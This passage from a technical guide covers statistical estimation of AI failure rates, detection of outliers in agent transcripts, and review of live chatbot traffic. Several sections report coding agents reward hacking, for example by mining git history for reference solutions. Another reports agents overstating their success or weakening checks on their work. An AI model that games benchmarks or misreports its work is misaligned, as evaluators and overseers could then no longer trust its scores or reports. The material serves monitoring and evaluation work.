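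√(0.04² × 0.250/250 + 0.96² × 0.0053/250) = 0.46 points

Neyman's rule gives the best division, 111 flagged and 389 unflagged conversations, and lowers the standard error to 0.40. Most of the labels go to the unflagged group, even though almost every conversation in it is harmless, because each missed case in the sample represents many others in the group.

These two figures are based on a flagged share of exactly 4%, which is right only if the claim is about these 10,000 conversations. For a claim about the chatbot in general, the calculation has to allow for the fact that another 10,000 conversations could have a somewhat different share. The table gives the standard error for both claims in percentage points.

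| How the team uses 500 human labels | The chatbot in general | These 10,000 only |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Plain PPI | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Human labels alone | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| PPI++ | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| By flag, 250 and 250 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| By flag, 111 and 389 | 0.41 | 0.38 |

The right-hand column is lower because the team has scanned every conversation the claim covers and labelled some of them. Plain PPI is then no longer worse than the human labels alone, but the gain is tiny. If the scanner has run before the team chooses its sample, sampling by flag is clearly the best use of the labels in this example.

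Lawyers use only the unflagged half of this design, in what they call an elusion test. After software picks out the relevant documents in a large collection, they read a random sample of the discarded ones to estimate what share is relevant. In the chatbot example, the elusion rate is only 51 / 9,600, or 0.5%, but those 51 conversations are a fifth of all the harmful ones. Even a scanner that flagged 400 conversations at random would have an elusion rate of only 2.6%. The rate therefore means little until the team converts it into a number of missed cases and compares that with the number found.

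The conversion is imprecise because reviewers find so few cases. If they find 2 harmful conversations among 389 unflagged ones, the exact 95% interval for the whole unflagged group runs from about 6 missed cases to nearly 180. With a sample of 250, there is a 26% chance that they find none, and the estimate would then be about 2.1%. The ± formula fails when the count is zero, so a team should report an exact interval for the unflagged group, even if it makes the result look less precise.

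### Published comparisons

Chen and colleagues prove that in large samples PPI++ is at least as precise as plain PPI, which is at least as precise as Rogan–Gladen, as in the table. For yes-or-no labels, PPI++ with the best λ is as precise as any standard method that uses the same random labels. In their simulations, people labelled 1%, 5% or 10% of 2,000 outputs, and the judge's recall and specificity were between 60% and 80%. PPI++ intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than plain PPI's. When recall and specificity were both 60%, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as PPI++ intervals. The simulated prevalence was never below 10%, so the results show little about rare failures.

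The researchers also used real votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers. The data included between 414 and 494 comparisons of Claude Opus 4 with each of three other models. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 judged the same answers, and the researchers estimated Claude's true win rate from these judgements and 10% of the human votes. In three of the six combinations of judge and opponent, the 90% interval from the judge's raw count never contained the true win rate in 1,000 random splits. The PPI++ intervals contained it about 90% of the time and were 27 to 30 percentage points wide, compared with 35 to 44 for plain PPI and 76 to 96 for Rogan–Gladen.

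The comparison doesn't include an estimate from the human votes alone. By the ordinary formula, 41 to 49 votes give a 90% interval 23 to 26 points wide, narrower than any of the corrected intervals. The judges were weak, with J between 0.14 and 0.46, and it seems that a team could have ignored them without losing anything. Any test of a correction should include this baseline.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that aims to get more out of a small number of labels. The method finds the combination of prevalence, recall and false positive rate that makes all the observed labels most probable, while keeping the last two within plausible ranges. For example, the scanner caught 12 of the 15 harmful conversations in the earlier sample, so the method would compute a 75% credible interval from these counts and allow only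 a recall between about 65% and 88%.

The restriction makes the estimate vary less from sample to sample, but adds some bias if the true recall or false positive rate lies outside the allowed range. On toxic comments and unsafe chatbot answers, the average squared error was up to about 9% lower than with PPI++ and similar methods, an improvement a team could also get by labelling about 10% more outputs. A version that treats outputs separately according to the judge's confidence reduced the squared error by up to about 30%, with the largest gains when there were the fewest labels.

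The researchers' theory covers only the simpler case of a fixed restriction, where more data does not remove the bias. In practice, they set the ranges from the same labels they use for the estimate, and this worked in their experiments. Their analysis also confirms that false alarms matter a lot when failures are rare. At a prevalence of 2.6%, an error in the assumed false positive rate biases the result 38 times as much as an equally large error in the recall.

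### Comparing two models with one set of labels

Reusing a scanner's recall and specificity from one chatbot on another saves labelling a second sample, but it can distort the corrected counts. Suppose both chatbots give harmful answers in 2.6% of conversations, but the second writes in a style that sets off more false alarms, lowering the scanner's specificity from 98% to 97%. The scanner would flag 5.0% of the second chatbot's conversations. Correcting this figure with the first chatbot's error rates would give 3.8%, so the second chatbot would appear to give harmful answers almost 50% more often than the first.

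Fiedler shows that this happens with real models and can reverse a comparison. Two judge models graded answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to MMLU-Pro questions. In biology, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the judges' raw grades put it 12 to 13 points behind. The Rogan–Gladen correction with shared error rates widened that gap to 22 points for one judge and 33 for the other, with intervals that excluded zero. The judges were much worse at grading Gemma, with J values of 0.09 and 0.18, compared with 0.38 and 0.53 for Qwen.

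Separate labels for each model helped but didn't solve the problem. Rogan–Gladen no longer gave a confident wrong answer, but its intervals were too wide to be useful. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 13 to 15 points, about three times the true lead, and three of its four intervals missed the true value.

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between them, with confidence intervals, before relying on a shared correction. In biology, the auditor would have seen the problem from these figures. In mathematics, where the two models were almost equally accurate, the intervals for the difference in J included zero, yet the shared correction still put Gemma 6 to 9 points behind, and that result looked reliable. PPI++ with separate labels for each model came within about a point of the truth. A small difference in J is therefore not enough to justify sharing a correction,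 and an auditor comparing the safety of two chatbots should normally collect labels for both.

### Choosing outputs to label as results arrive

*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out that most of these methods assume the team decides which outputs to label before it sees any results. But if early labels show that the scanner is reliable on questions about sleep and unreliable on questions about medication, it would be wasteful to keep labelling both at the same rate.

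*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* describes a way to adapt which outputs people label as the labels come in. As each output arrives, a program uses the human labels so far and the scores of several judge models to predict how uncertain the output's human label is. It then decides at random whether to send the output to a person, with a higher chance when the label is more uncertain. Each human label is weighted by one divided by that chance, so an output that had a 2% chance of being chosen counts as 50 outputs.

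Every output needs some minimum chance of selection for human labeling. Without one, the program could stop selecting outputs of a kind that the judges always label harmless, and nobody would find out if the judges were wrong. The minimum also limits how much weight any single label can get.

In a simulation, this approach needed about 10% fewer human labels than choosing outputs at random. Choosing outputs the judges were undecided about was no better than random. Choosing outputs where the judges disagreed with one another was clearly worse, which matters because many teams would probably send those to a person first. Judges can agree on a label that people would dispute, or disagree about an output that any person would find easy.

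An ordinary confidence interval is unreliable if a team stops labelling as soon as the result looks precise enough. If an evaluator calculates a 95% interval after each of ten equal batches, there is about a 19% chance that at least one of the ten intervals misses the true rate. When failures are rare, the interval is also narrowest if the sample happens to contain few of them, so an evaluator who stops when the interval looks narrow will tend to stop when the estimate is too low.

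A confidence sequence is a series of intervals that, with 95% probability, all contain the true rate, however long the series runs. One way to construct it is to imagine a gambler who starts with one pound for each possible rate and uses it to bet against that rate as the labels come in. If a rate is correct, the bets against it are fair, so the chance that the gambler ever turns that pound into 20 is at most 1 in 20. The interval consists of the rates for which the gambler hasn't yet reached 20 pounds. The evaluator can check the interval after every label and stop at any point.

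On Chatbot Arena data, the combined method needed about 870 human labels to reach an interval 10 points wide, compared with about 1,100 for the best alternative. Being able to stop at any time makes the interval wider, though. In the simulation, after about 2,000 labels, it was 5.4 points wide, compared with 3.4 for an ordinary interval calculated once at the end. A team that can commit to a number of labels in advance is better off doing so. The guarantee also assumes that the outputs come independently from a source that doesn't change, but a chatbot's traffic often changes when the developer updates the model or news events prompt new questions.

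### When corrections fail

Every correction assumes that the labelled sample tells the team something about the outputs it wants to describe. Suppose the team labelled its 500 conversations in January, when 2.6% were harmful. By March the true rate has doubled to 5.1%, while the scanner's recall and specificity are unchanged, so it now flags 6.0%. If the team reuses the January labels, the methods give very different answers:

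| Method | Estimate for March |
|---|---|
| True rate | 5.1% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 5.1% |
| Plain PPI | 4.6% |
| PPI++ | 3.5% |

PPI++ does worst because it relies most on the January rate. Rogan–Gladen gives the right answer here only because the scanner's error rates stayed the same. New kinds of conversation could easily change those too. None of the intervals would reveal the problem, so a team that tracks a rate over time needs to label a new random sample in every period, even a small one.

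Corrections also become unreliable when people find very few positive cases. If 10 of the 10,000 conversations were harmful, a random sample of 500 would contain none of them 60% of the time, and the team couldn't calculate recall. The specificity would still have a standard error of about 0.6 points, six times the rate the team is trying to measure. It would be better for reviewers to read all of the roughly 208 conversations the scanner would flag and confirm the 8 real cases. If they used the other 292 labels on unflagged conversations and found nothing, up to about 100 missed cases would still be possible. The team could then report between 8 and about 108 harmful conversations.

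Errors in the human labels are the hardest failure to notice. All these methods estimate how the reviewers would label the outputs if they read every one. If reviewers miss a fifth of harmful answers and wrongly flag 1% of harmless ones, the corrected rate will settle at 3.0% instead of the true 2.6%, however many labels they add.

Sampling by flag is especially sensitive to reviewer errors, because each of the 389 unflagged conversations in the sample represents about 25. If reviewers wrongly called 1% of them harmful, they would add about four false cases to the two real ones, and the estimated number of missed cases would triple. A second reviewer should check every unflagged conversation that the first labels harmful. There will usually be only a few, so this takes about an hour.

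## Finding outputs that differ from the rest

A scanner finds only what someone has set it up to detect. To find failures nobody has described yet, a team can look for outliers, which are outputs that differ markedly from the rest, and have people read those first.

Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026) give an example in *Hodoscope* of what a scanner can miss. A coding agent had used "git log", which lists a project's past changes, to find the finished fix for the bug it was supposed to solve. When the researchers showed this to Claude Opus 4.6, the model treated it as a routine step. It identified the problem only after they gave it a report describing the exploit.

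### Unusual values in recorded data

The simplest way to find unusual outputs is to sort the runs by a number the system already records, such as length, number of steps, cost or number of tool errors, and read those at both ends of the list. METR found some of the reward hacking in its MALT dataset by following up odd scores.

With many runs, the team needs a rule for what counts as unusual. A common one flags values more than three standard deviations from the mean, but an extreme value shifts both. Suppose ten runs of one task take 40, 42, 45, 47, 50, 52, 55, 58, 60 and 400 steps. The mean is 85 and the standard deviation 111, so the longest run is only 2.8 standard deviations away and the rule doesn't flag it. With ten runs, no value can be more than 2.85 standard deviations from the mean, however extreme it is. Medians avoid this problem:

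|value − median| / (1.4826 × median distance from the median)

The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator roughly equal to the standard deviation when values follow a bell curve. Here the median is 51 and the median distance from it is 6.5, so the run with 400 steps scores 36 and no other run scores above 1.2.

However, four hundred steps might be normal for a harder task. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026), which deals with errors in materials databases, replaces the median with a prediction for each record. A model predicts the value from the record's other features, and the record is left out of the training data so that the model can't memorise the answer. Evaluators could similarly predict how many steps an agent takes, or its score, from the task and the agent's model, then read the runs furthest from the prediction.

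A surprising score led staff at Poolside, a company that builds coding models, to a real problem. In *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, Martin describes a model in training whose score on SWE-Bench Pro jumped 20% over a weekend to about 64%, enough for first place on the leaderboard. Its scores on other benchmarks showed no similar jump, so the team suspected reward hacking. The hacks Martin describes include searching a project's local history and finding the reference solution online.

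Other odd numbers have ordinary explanations. SWE-bench (2025) investigated a submission called Honeycomb because an unusually high share of its answers matched the reference fix exactly. Someone had apparently uploaded the wrong file, which had 2,236 answers for a benchmark of 500 tasks. Of the 500 answers that counted, 16 (3.2%) matched exactly, which was a normal share.

### Distances between texts

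Recorded numbers reflect little of a transcript's content, so a team can use embeddings to compare content. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model calculates from a text, and texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. *Text-ADBench* (2025) describes three ways to find anomalies with language models: feeding embeddings into ordinary outlier detectors, prompting a model directly, and training a model further for the purpose.

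The simplest detector flags texts that are far from their nearest neighbours. This works badly when some kinds of text vary more than others. Password-reset conversations are nearly identical, while short stories differ widely, so an ordinary story can be further from its neighbours than a password-reset conversation that went wrong.

The local outlier factor, which Markus Breunig and colleagues published in 2000, deals with this by comparing each text's distances with those of its neighbours. It works as follows, here with two neighbours per conversation:

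1. Find the two nearest neighbours of each conversation.
2. Measure the distance to each neighbour. If the neighbour's own second-nearest conversation is further away than that, use the larger distance instead, so that near-duplicates don't distort the result.
3. Average the two distances to get the conversation's typical gap.
4. Divide this gap by each neighbour's gap and average the two results.

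Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same if each conversation is a point on a line. Suppose three normal password conversations are at 0, 1 and 2, an odd one is at 6, and three stories are at 100, 110 and 120. The odd conversation's nearest neighbours are at 2 and 1, so its distances are 4 and 5 and its gap is 4.5. The neighbours' gaps are 1.5 and 2. Dividing 4.5 by each of these gives 3 and 2.25, which average about 2.6.

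| Conversation | Position | Distance to second-nearest | Typical gap | Local outlier factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password | 0 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Password | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.3 |
| Password | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Odd password | 6 | 5 | 4.5 | 2.6 |
| Story | 100 | 20 | 15 | 0.9 |
| Story | 110 | 10 | 20 | 1.3 |
| Story | 120 | 20 | 15 | 0.9 |

A factor near 1 means a conversation is about as isolated as its neighbours. Ranking by distance alone would have put all three stories ahead of the odd conversation.

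The number of neighbours matters. If three agents use the same strange trick, each has two close neighbours, so a calculation with two neighbours would give each a factor near 1 and miss all three. Teams often use about 20.

An isolation forest finds unusual texts without comparing pairs of texts. It picks one of the numbers in the embedding at random, splits the texts into two groups at a random value of that number, and repeats this within each group until each text is alone. Unusual texts tend to need fewer splits, so the detector averages each text's split count over many repetitions and flags the texts with the lowest averages.

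### A test on agent runs

*Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) tested several detectors on agents' plans and sequences of tool calls. The main test set had 1,000 normal sequences and 836 in which GPT-5 had inserted one to three steps that didn't belong, such as closing a music app in the middle of a music task.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | 43% | 70% | 0.53 |
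| One-class SVM | 45% | 71% | 0.55 |
| Variational autoencoder | 86% | 57% | 0.69 |
| Trajectory Guard | 94% | 91% | 0.92 |
| Gemini Flash 1.5 as a judge | 93% | 98% | 0.95 |

A one-class SVM draws a boundary around normal data, and a variational autoencoder learns to compress and rebuild normal data, then flags whatever it rebuilds badly. The isolation forest and the one-class SVM both did worse here than flagging every sequence, which would have given an F1 of 0.63 because about 46% of the sequences were anomalous.

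Advani blames the detectors' input, which was the average embedding of all the steps in a sequence. One strange step among many normal ones hardly changes that average. Trajectory Guard, a small neural network, reads the steps in order and checks them against the task. It takes about 32 milliseconds per sequence, while the language model judges took at least 557. Its F1 fell from 0.96 on sequences of two to five steps to 0.87 on those with more than ten, which is a concern for agent runs with hundreds of steps.

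Inserted mistakes may also be easier to spot than real ones. Trajectory Guard caught 86% of 3,802 anomalous sequences from a security benchmark and 92% of 184 real failure logs, but these sets had no normal sequences, so its false alarm rate couldn't be measured on them. *TrajAD* (2026) reports that general-purpose models struggled to recognise anomalous runs, in apparent contrast to Gemini's 0.95. *TrajAD* altered good runs and then completed them, so the later steps may have fitted the mistake better than in Advani's data.

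### Behaviour found in only one group

Some misbehaviour recurs across many outputs. For example, a model that finds a shortcut may use it in dozens of runs, and these form their own cluster. A team can therefore sort the embeddings into clusters and read a few examples from each, starting with small clusters and those that did not exist last month. Anthropic's Clio groups users' conversations in a similar way.

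Clusters are more informative when the team has something to compare them with, such as another model on the same tasks. Zhong and colleagues built Hodoscope for such comparisons. A language model first summarises every tool call in two short lines, covering the action and its likely purpose, without names specific to the project. Hodoscope embeds the summaries, places them on a two-dimensional map and calculates how densely each group's actions fill each part of it. At any point on the map,

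difference = density of the chosen group − average density of the other groups

Red areas on the map mark where the chosen group is overrepresented, and the reviewer clicks on points there to read the actions. Hodoscope can also produce a reading list. It begins with the action where the difference is greatest, then repeatedly adds the action with the highest score:

score = weight × distance to the nearest action already on the list

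The weight rises with the difference in density. Multiplying by the distance prevents the list from filling up with near-copies of the first action.

On Commit0, a benchmark in which agents rewrite code that has been removed from a project, the map showed a cluster of git-history commands used mainly by MiniMax-M2.5. Agents could look up the removed code in the history and copy it. After the maintainers closed this loophole, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models lost about 12.5 points each. All the scores are multiples of a sixteenth, so the smaller drops are probably two tasks each and could partly be chance. MiniMax-M2.5's average running time rose from 376 to 1,404 seconds after the fix, so a reviewer might also have found the loophole by noticing its suspiciously short runs.

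Zhong and colleagues then measured how many actions a reviewer would read before reaching the first confirmed case. Besides Commit0, they used GPT-5's runs on ImpossibleBench, whose tasks can only be passed by cheating, and runs of the model iQuest on a faulty version of SWE-bench.

| Reading order | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | iQuest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hodoscope | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Hodoscope without comparing groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
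| Hodoscope without summaries | 3 | 8 | 31 |
| HDBSCAN | 4 | 20 | 87 |
| Random | 6 | 91 | 29 |

The researchers used HDBSCAN, a standard clustering method, to find actions that fitted none of the other groups' clusters. It did worse than random order on iQuest, even though they had tuned it with the correct answers. They point out that it can't distinguish one-off oddities from a concentrated pattern.

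Hodoscope saves reviewers a modest amount of time. Each action is a single tool call, so reviewing even 91 of them at a minute each would take about an hour and a half. The map may help more by showing repetition. A reviewer who sees one git command in a random list could easily dismiss it, as Claude did, but 79 such commands in a cluster that other models lack are harder to ignore.

Once reviewers have identified a new behaviour, they can add examples of it to a scanner's instructions. When Zhong and colleagues added six examples, GPT-4o-mini's AUROC rose from 0.62 to 0.68. But the share of cheating that GPT-5.4-mini caught at a 5% false positive rate fell from 86% to 58%, perhaps because the examples narrowed its focus too much. The team therefore needs to validate the scanner again after adding examples.

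### Docent

Docent, a tool from the nonprofit research lab Transluce, combines searching, clustering and comparison. The user describes a behaviour in words and a language model looks for it in the transcripts. Transluce's *Search and clustering* shows a user filtering for failed runs, searching them for faults in the agent's environment and grouping the results to find the most common faults. Transluce's *Analysis Plans* recommends clustering again within each category to make the groups more specific.

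To compare two models, Docent selects tasks on which one did worse than the other. A language model then compares a successful and a failed run of the same task. Transluce used this method to investigate why GPT-5.1 Codex did worse than GPT-5 Codex on Terminal-Bench.

*Analyzing long agent transcripts*, a short post by Transluce, describes an early use of Docent on InterCode, a set of cybersecurity tasks. Docent found that the agents' environment lacked some software packages, and adding them raised the share of solved tasks from 68.6% to 78%. It also found a transcript in which GPT-4o, after failing repeatedly, wrote nonsense about "chestnut facts". The missing packages affected the score more, although the nonsense was stranger.

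In a demonstration for Transluce's *Introducing Analysis Plans* (2026), the coding agent Claude Code wrote a plan that selected 200 solved runs from the benchmark SWE-rebench and had GPT-5.5 check each for cheating. The analysis found cases in about 15 minutes. Transluce warns that coding agents can cherry-pick examples, so Docent displays every query, prompt and result for a person to check. The plan covered only solved runs, so it couldn't find agents that cheated and still failed.

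Zhong and colleagues object that Docent's users must already have a behaviour in mind. This is mostly fair, although Transluce reports that users have also applied it to anomalies in long reasoning traces and unexpected behaviour during training. A user can ask a broad question, such as whether the agent did anything surprising, but the answer depends on what the model classifies as surprising.

### When detectors disagree

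If two methods disagree about whether to flag an output, one of them is probably wrong or the rule is unclear, so the output is worth reading. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* applies the same idea to its database. If independently trained models disagree strongly about a record, either the record or the models are unreliable.

In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study of 8,600 real coding sessions, Transluce used model judges to look for agents that overstated their success or weakened the checks on their work. For every case marked severe, GPT-5.6 Sol made the best argument that the behaviour was absent, then decided whether to overturn the judgement. Staff read the cases on which the models disagreed and revised the rules. Because GPT-5.6 Sol challenged only severe flags, this procedure could reveal false alarms but not missed cases.

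In the previous section's simulation, disagreement between judges was a poor guide to which outputs people should label for estimating a rate. It is better suited to finding unclear rules. Agreement can also be useful. *From Benchmark Performance to Tool Deployment* (2026), a study of image inspection, had several detectors re-examine training images that were supposed to be normal. If six or more flagged an image, the researchers put it forward for expert review instead of relabeling it automatically, which was sensible because detectors can share a mistake.

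### Forty real cases among a thousand flags

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when the behaviour it looks for is rare. Suppose 50 of 100,000 transcripts are bad, and a detector has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 1%. It flags 40 of the 50 bad transcripts and about 1,000 of the 99,950 others, so only 3.8% of the flagged transcripts are bad. A reviewer who spends ten minutes on each of the 1,040 flagged transcripts needs 173 hours, more than four working weeks.

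| False positive rate | Flagged | Share that are real | Reading time | Time per real case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5,038 | 0.8% | 840 hours | 21 hours |
| 1% | 1,040 | 3.8% | 173 hours | 4.3 hours |
| 0.1% | 140 | 29% | 23 hours | 35 minutes |
| 0.01% | 50 | 80% | 8 hours | 12 minutes |

Trajectory Guard's results on its main test set imply a false positive rate of about 5%, so a detector with an F1 of 0.92 could still leave reviewers with about 4,900 transcripts to read.

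The detector with a 1% false positive rate is still far better than reading at random, which would take about 333 hours per bad transcript. Without changing the detector, the team can also cut the total reading time from 173 hours to about 40 by marking the suspicious step, so that a reviewer can dismiss a false alarm in two minutes.

A language model could also reread the 1,040 flagged transcripts. If it keeps 90% of the real cases and 5% of the false alarms, 36 real cases and 50 false alarms remain, which take about 14 hours to read. The model would also discard four real cases, bringing the total missed to 14 out of 50. The actual results could be worse, because transcripts that mislead the detector may mislead the language model too.

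### What a search for outliers misses

A failure that affects a third of all runs is too common to show up as an outlier. If a tool is missing from every agent's environment, the resulting failures will look like normal behaviour, and comparing models won't help if they all fail in the same way. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that their method loses its advantage when misbehaviour is equally common in every group, and that misbehaviour in a single run may not form a visible cluster.

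Most unusual outputs are harmless. A conversation may stand out because it is in Welsh, or because the model tends to debug differently. Which outputs stand out also depends on the features the team has chosen. A search by length won't find a short answer with a dangerous drug dose, and embeddings of raw agent actions may group them by software project instead of by what the agent was doing.

Cases found this way can't establish prevalence. The 40 confirmed transcripts show that at least 0.04% of the 100,000 are bad, but not how many others the detector missed.

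*PairAudit* (2026), a study of detectors for linked records, points out that a detector can be confidently wrong about new patterns. Reading the cases a detector is least sure about therefore won't reveal everything it overlooks.

Reviewers should therefore read a random sample as well as searching for outliers. Reading 300 random transcripts adds 50 hours to the 173. The sample has only a 14% chance of including even one of the 50 bad transcripts, so it can't replace the detector, but it will almost certainly include an example of any failure that affects more than a few percent of transcripts. If reviewers find six cases of a failure that the detector never flags, the estimated rate is 2%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 0.9% to 4.3%, or about 900 to 4,300 of the 100,000 transcripts.

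## Reviewing the live traffic of a deployed system

The methods so far describe a fixed set of outputs. A deployed chatbot produces new ones every day, so its reviewers repeat the same steps each week and compare the results with those from earlier weeks.

### A week of review

Suppose the health chatbot now has 100,000 conversations a week. Its team can read 800 of them, which takes about 133 hours at ten minutes each.

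The operator first has to log every conversation. Kirgis and colleagues divide an agent's log into inputs, execution and outputs, and note that the inputs can be hard to reconstruct because the benchmark, the software around the model and the model's provider may each add instructions. Deployed products have the same problem, so the operator should store the exact instructions, tools and model version with each conversation. Otherwise, a reviewer won't be able to tell whether an agent that issued a refund broke a rule.

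Before anyone reads the log, a program replaces names, addresses and phone numbers with placeholders. This reduces the risk to users but doesn't make the text anonymous, since "the only midwife on the island" identifies someone without a name. Removing too much makes some responses impossible to assess. For example, a reviewer can't judge a suggested dose without seeing that the patient is four years old. A few authorised staff usually need a way to link a conversation back to an account, in case someone is in danger.

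A scanner then goes through all 100,000 conversations and flags, say, 1,000. That is more than the team can read, so it puts them in a queue. A simple way to order the queue is

priority = probability that the harm is real × severity

The team can rank cases for review by multiplying the probability of a problem by its severity. A case with a 20% chance of a dangerous dose, which has a severity of 10, scores 2. It comes before a case with a 90% chance of a rude reply, which has a severity of 1 and so scores 0.9. Mild cases could wait forever under this rule, so the team should raise a case's priority the longer it waits.

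Reviewers read the top 300 conversations in the queue and another 500 drawn at random from all the traffic. About 495 of the 500 will be unflagged, so reviewers can use them to find failures the scanner misses. The team doesn't sample only from unflagged conversations because that group changes whenever someone adjusts the scanner, which would change its failure rate even if the chatbot behaved as before.

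If 120 of the 300 conversations from the queue and 10 of the 500 in the sample are harmful, the estimated rate across all traffic is 2%, or about 2,000 harmful conversations a week. The queue found only about 6% of them, though it should include many of the worst.

The team then acts on what it found. It might correct the chatbot's instructions, block a type of answer, close an account or contact a user at risk. Finally, it adds rules to the codebook for cases that reviewers couldn't settle, gives the scanner examples of what it missed, and tests the new scanner on previously unused labels.

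### How live traffic differs from a test set

In live traffic, users decide which system gets which task, so a model that fails more often than another may be getting harder tasks. A test avoids this problem by giving every model the same tasks. Stanford AIMS Lab's *SWE-chat* presents real coding sessions in the form of a benchmark, but it has an answer from only one system for each prompt.

Users also change what they ask and how they ask it. People may reword requests that the system refuses, so a scanner that caught 90% of dangerous requests in spring may catch a smaller share by autumn.

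A test usually has an answer key, but evidence about live outputs often arrives late. The AIMS Lab, for example, uses a judge model to infer from a developer's next message whether they accepted the agent's work. Reviewers might learn of a wrong drug dose only from a complaint weeks later. If half of all complaints arrive within a week and the rest within a month, the latest week will always look about half as bad as the older ones. Counting only complaints that arrive within seven days of the output makes the weeks comparable.

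Some outputs can't be labelled on their own. In a 2026 update on its work on sensitive conversations, OpenAI notes that signs of risk can be subtle, spread over several messages, and clear only with time. A reviewer who sees only one message from such a conversation may be unable to recognise the danger.

Privacy is perhaps the biggest difference between reviewing live traffic and reviewing tests. Test transcripts usually contain no private information, but users of a live system write about their illnesses, debts and unpublished work. A company may not want its own staff to read live transcripts freely, let alone outsiders.

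### OpenAI's estimates of rare conversations

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how often ChatGPT users show signs of a mental health crisis or an unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. OpenAI wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, that describe the signs of each problem and good and bad responses to it. Outside mental health experts reviewed its definitions. More than 170 clinicians helped, for instance by writing ideal answers or rating responses.

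| | Users in a given week | Messages | Undesired answers compared with GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 39% fewer (677 answers) |
| Suicide or self-harm | 0.15% | 0.05% | 52% fewer (630 answers) |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 42% fewer (507 answers) |

The percentages in a column can't be added up, because some people show signs of more than one problem. In the suicide row, the figure for users includes only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

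OpenAI calls these figures an initial analysis that may change materially, because small differences in measurement have a large effect on estimates of rare events. At a rate of 0.01%, even a detector with a specificity of 99.9% would raise about ten false alarms for every real case. OpenAI says it has to tolerate some false positives to get useful recall. But the announcement gives no precision, recall, sample size or confidence interval for the estimates, so an outsider can't rule out that the 0.15% figure is really 0.05% or 0.3%.

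Rates per user are even more sensitive to false alarms. If a detector wrongly flags one message in 10,000, someone who sends 50 messages a week has a 0.5% chance of at least one false flag that week, more than three times the reported 0.15%. An analyst who counted every user with a flagged message would therefore greatly overestimate the rate, and heavy users would look more troubled than they are. OpenAI doesn't explain how it calculates the user rate from flagged messages, and it may well confirm the flags first.

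Two clinicians agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether an answer was desirable. If each answer has one correct label, the clinicians' average error rate is at least 11.5% to 14.5%. The clinicians were judging the quality of ChatGPT's answers, not whether the user was in a crisis, so their agreement doesn't support the estimated rates.

There is better evidence that the answers improved. OpenAI estimates that undesired answers in live traffic fell by 65% to 80% after it updated GPT-5. Clinicians preferred the new model to GPT-4o in all three areas, and automated tests rated 91% to 97% of its answers as compliant, compared with 27% to 77% for the previous GPT-5. The size of the improvement is less certain. The two comparisons used different older models, so they don't show how well the automated grader agrees with clinicians. OpenAI also chose difficult conversations for the tests, and cautions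 that the error rates on them don't represent ordinary traffic.

### Clio's clusters in place of conversations

Anthropic built Clio in 2024 to study how people use its chatbot Claude without having staff read their conversations. A small model summarises each conversation, for example by stating what the user asked for (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, *Clio*, 2024). Clio then turns the summaries into embeddings, groups similar ones, and has a larger model write a title and description for each group. Analysts see only these descriptions and some statistics. The estimated cost for 100,000 conversations was about $49.

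Clio protects privacy in four ways. The model leaves private details out of the summaries and out of the cluster descriptions. Clio discards clusters with too few accounts or conversations. Another model then reads the descriptions and removes any cluster that still contains private information. In a test on 5,000 real conversations, none of the final clusters contained private information.

To check accuracy, the team generated 19,476 artificial conversations in several languages, with known topics. Clio assigned 94% to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Real conversations are probably messier than ones a model wrote about a chosen topic. The team also checked each step by hand and found that about 3% of conversations didn't clearly fit their cluster's description. Both checks concerned topics, so they are weak evidence that Clio can detect whether Claude behaved well.

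When Anthropic uses Clio to look for abuse, it drops the minimum cluster size and the final privacy check to trace results to individual accounts. Only a small number of authorised staff can see these results. In one case, Clio found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but together the conversations revealed a coordinated network, which Anthropic removed.

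Anthropic also used Clio to check its safety classifiers for mistakes. Claude rated each conversation from 1 to 5 for how concerning it was, and the team looked for clusters where these ratings and the classifiers disagreed. The classifiers wrongly flagged job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters, and often missed translations of sexually explicit text. The team treated Claude's ratings as correct, so this comparison couldn't reveal anything that both Claude and the classifiers missed.

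Clio finds patterns that occur in many conversations. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse and can't prove that a behaviour is absent.

Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a later use of the system, now called Anthropic Insights. Groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. They wrote questions, Claude answered them for every conversation, and the groups received only the resulting categories and counts.

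Mistakes were hard to catch because nobody could read the conversations. The groups first tried their questions on WildChat, a public dataset where they could check the answers, but some questions that worked there gave misleading categories on Claude's traffic. The Stanford group reported that over half of the conversations involved consequential tasks, meaning work that affects other people or is hard to undo. That figure depends on Claude's judgement of what is consequential, which the researchers couldn't check against the conversations.

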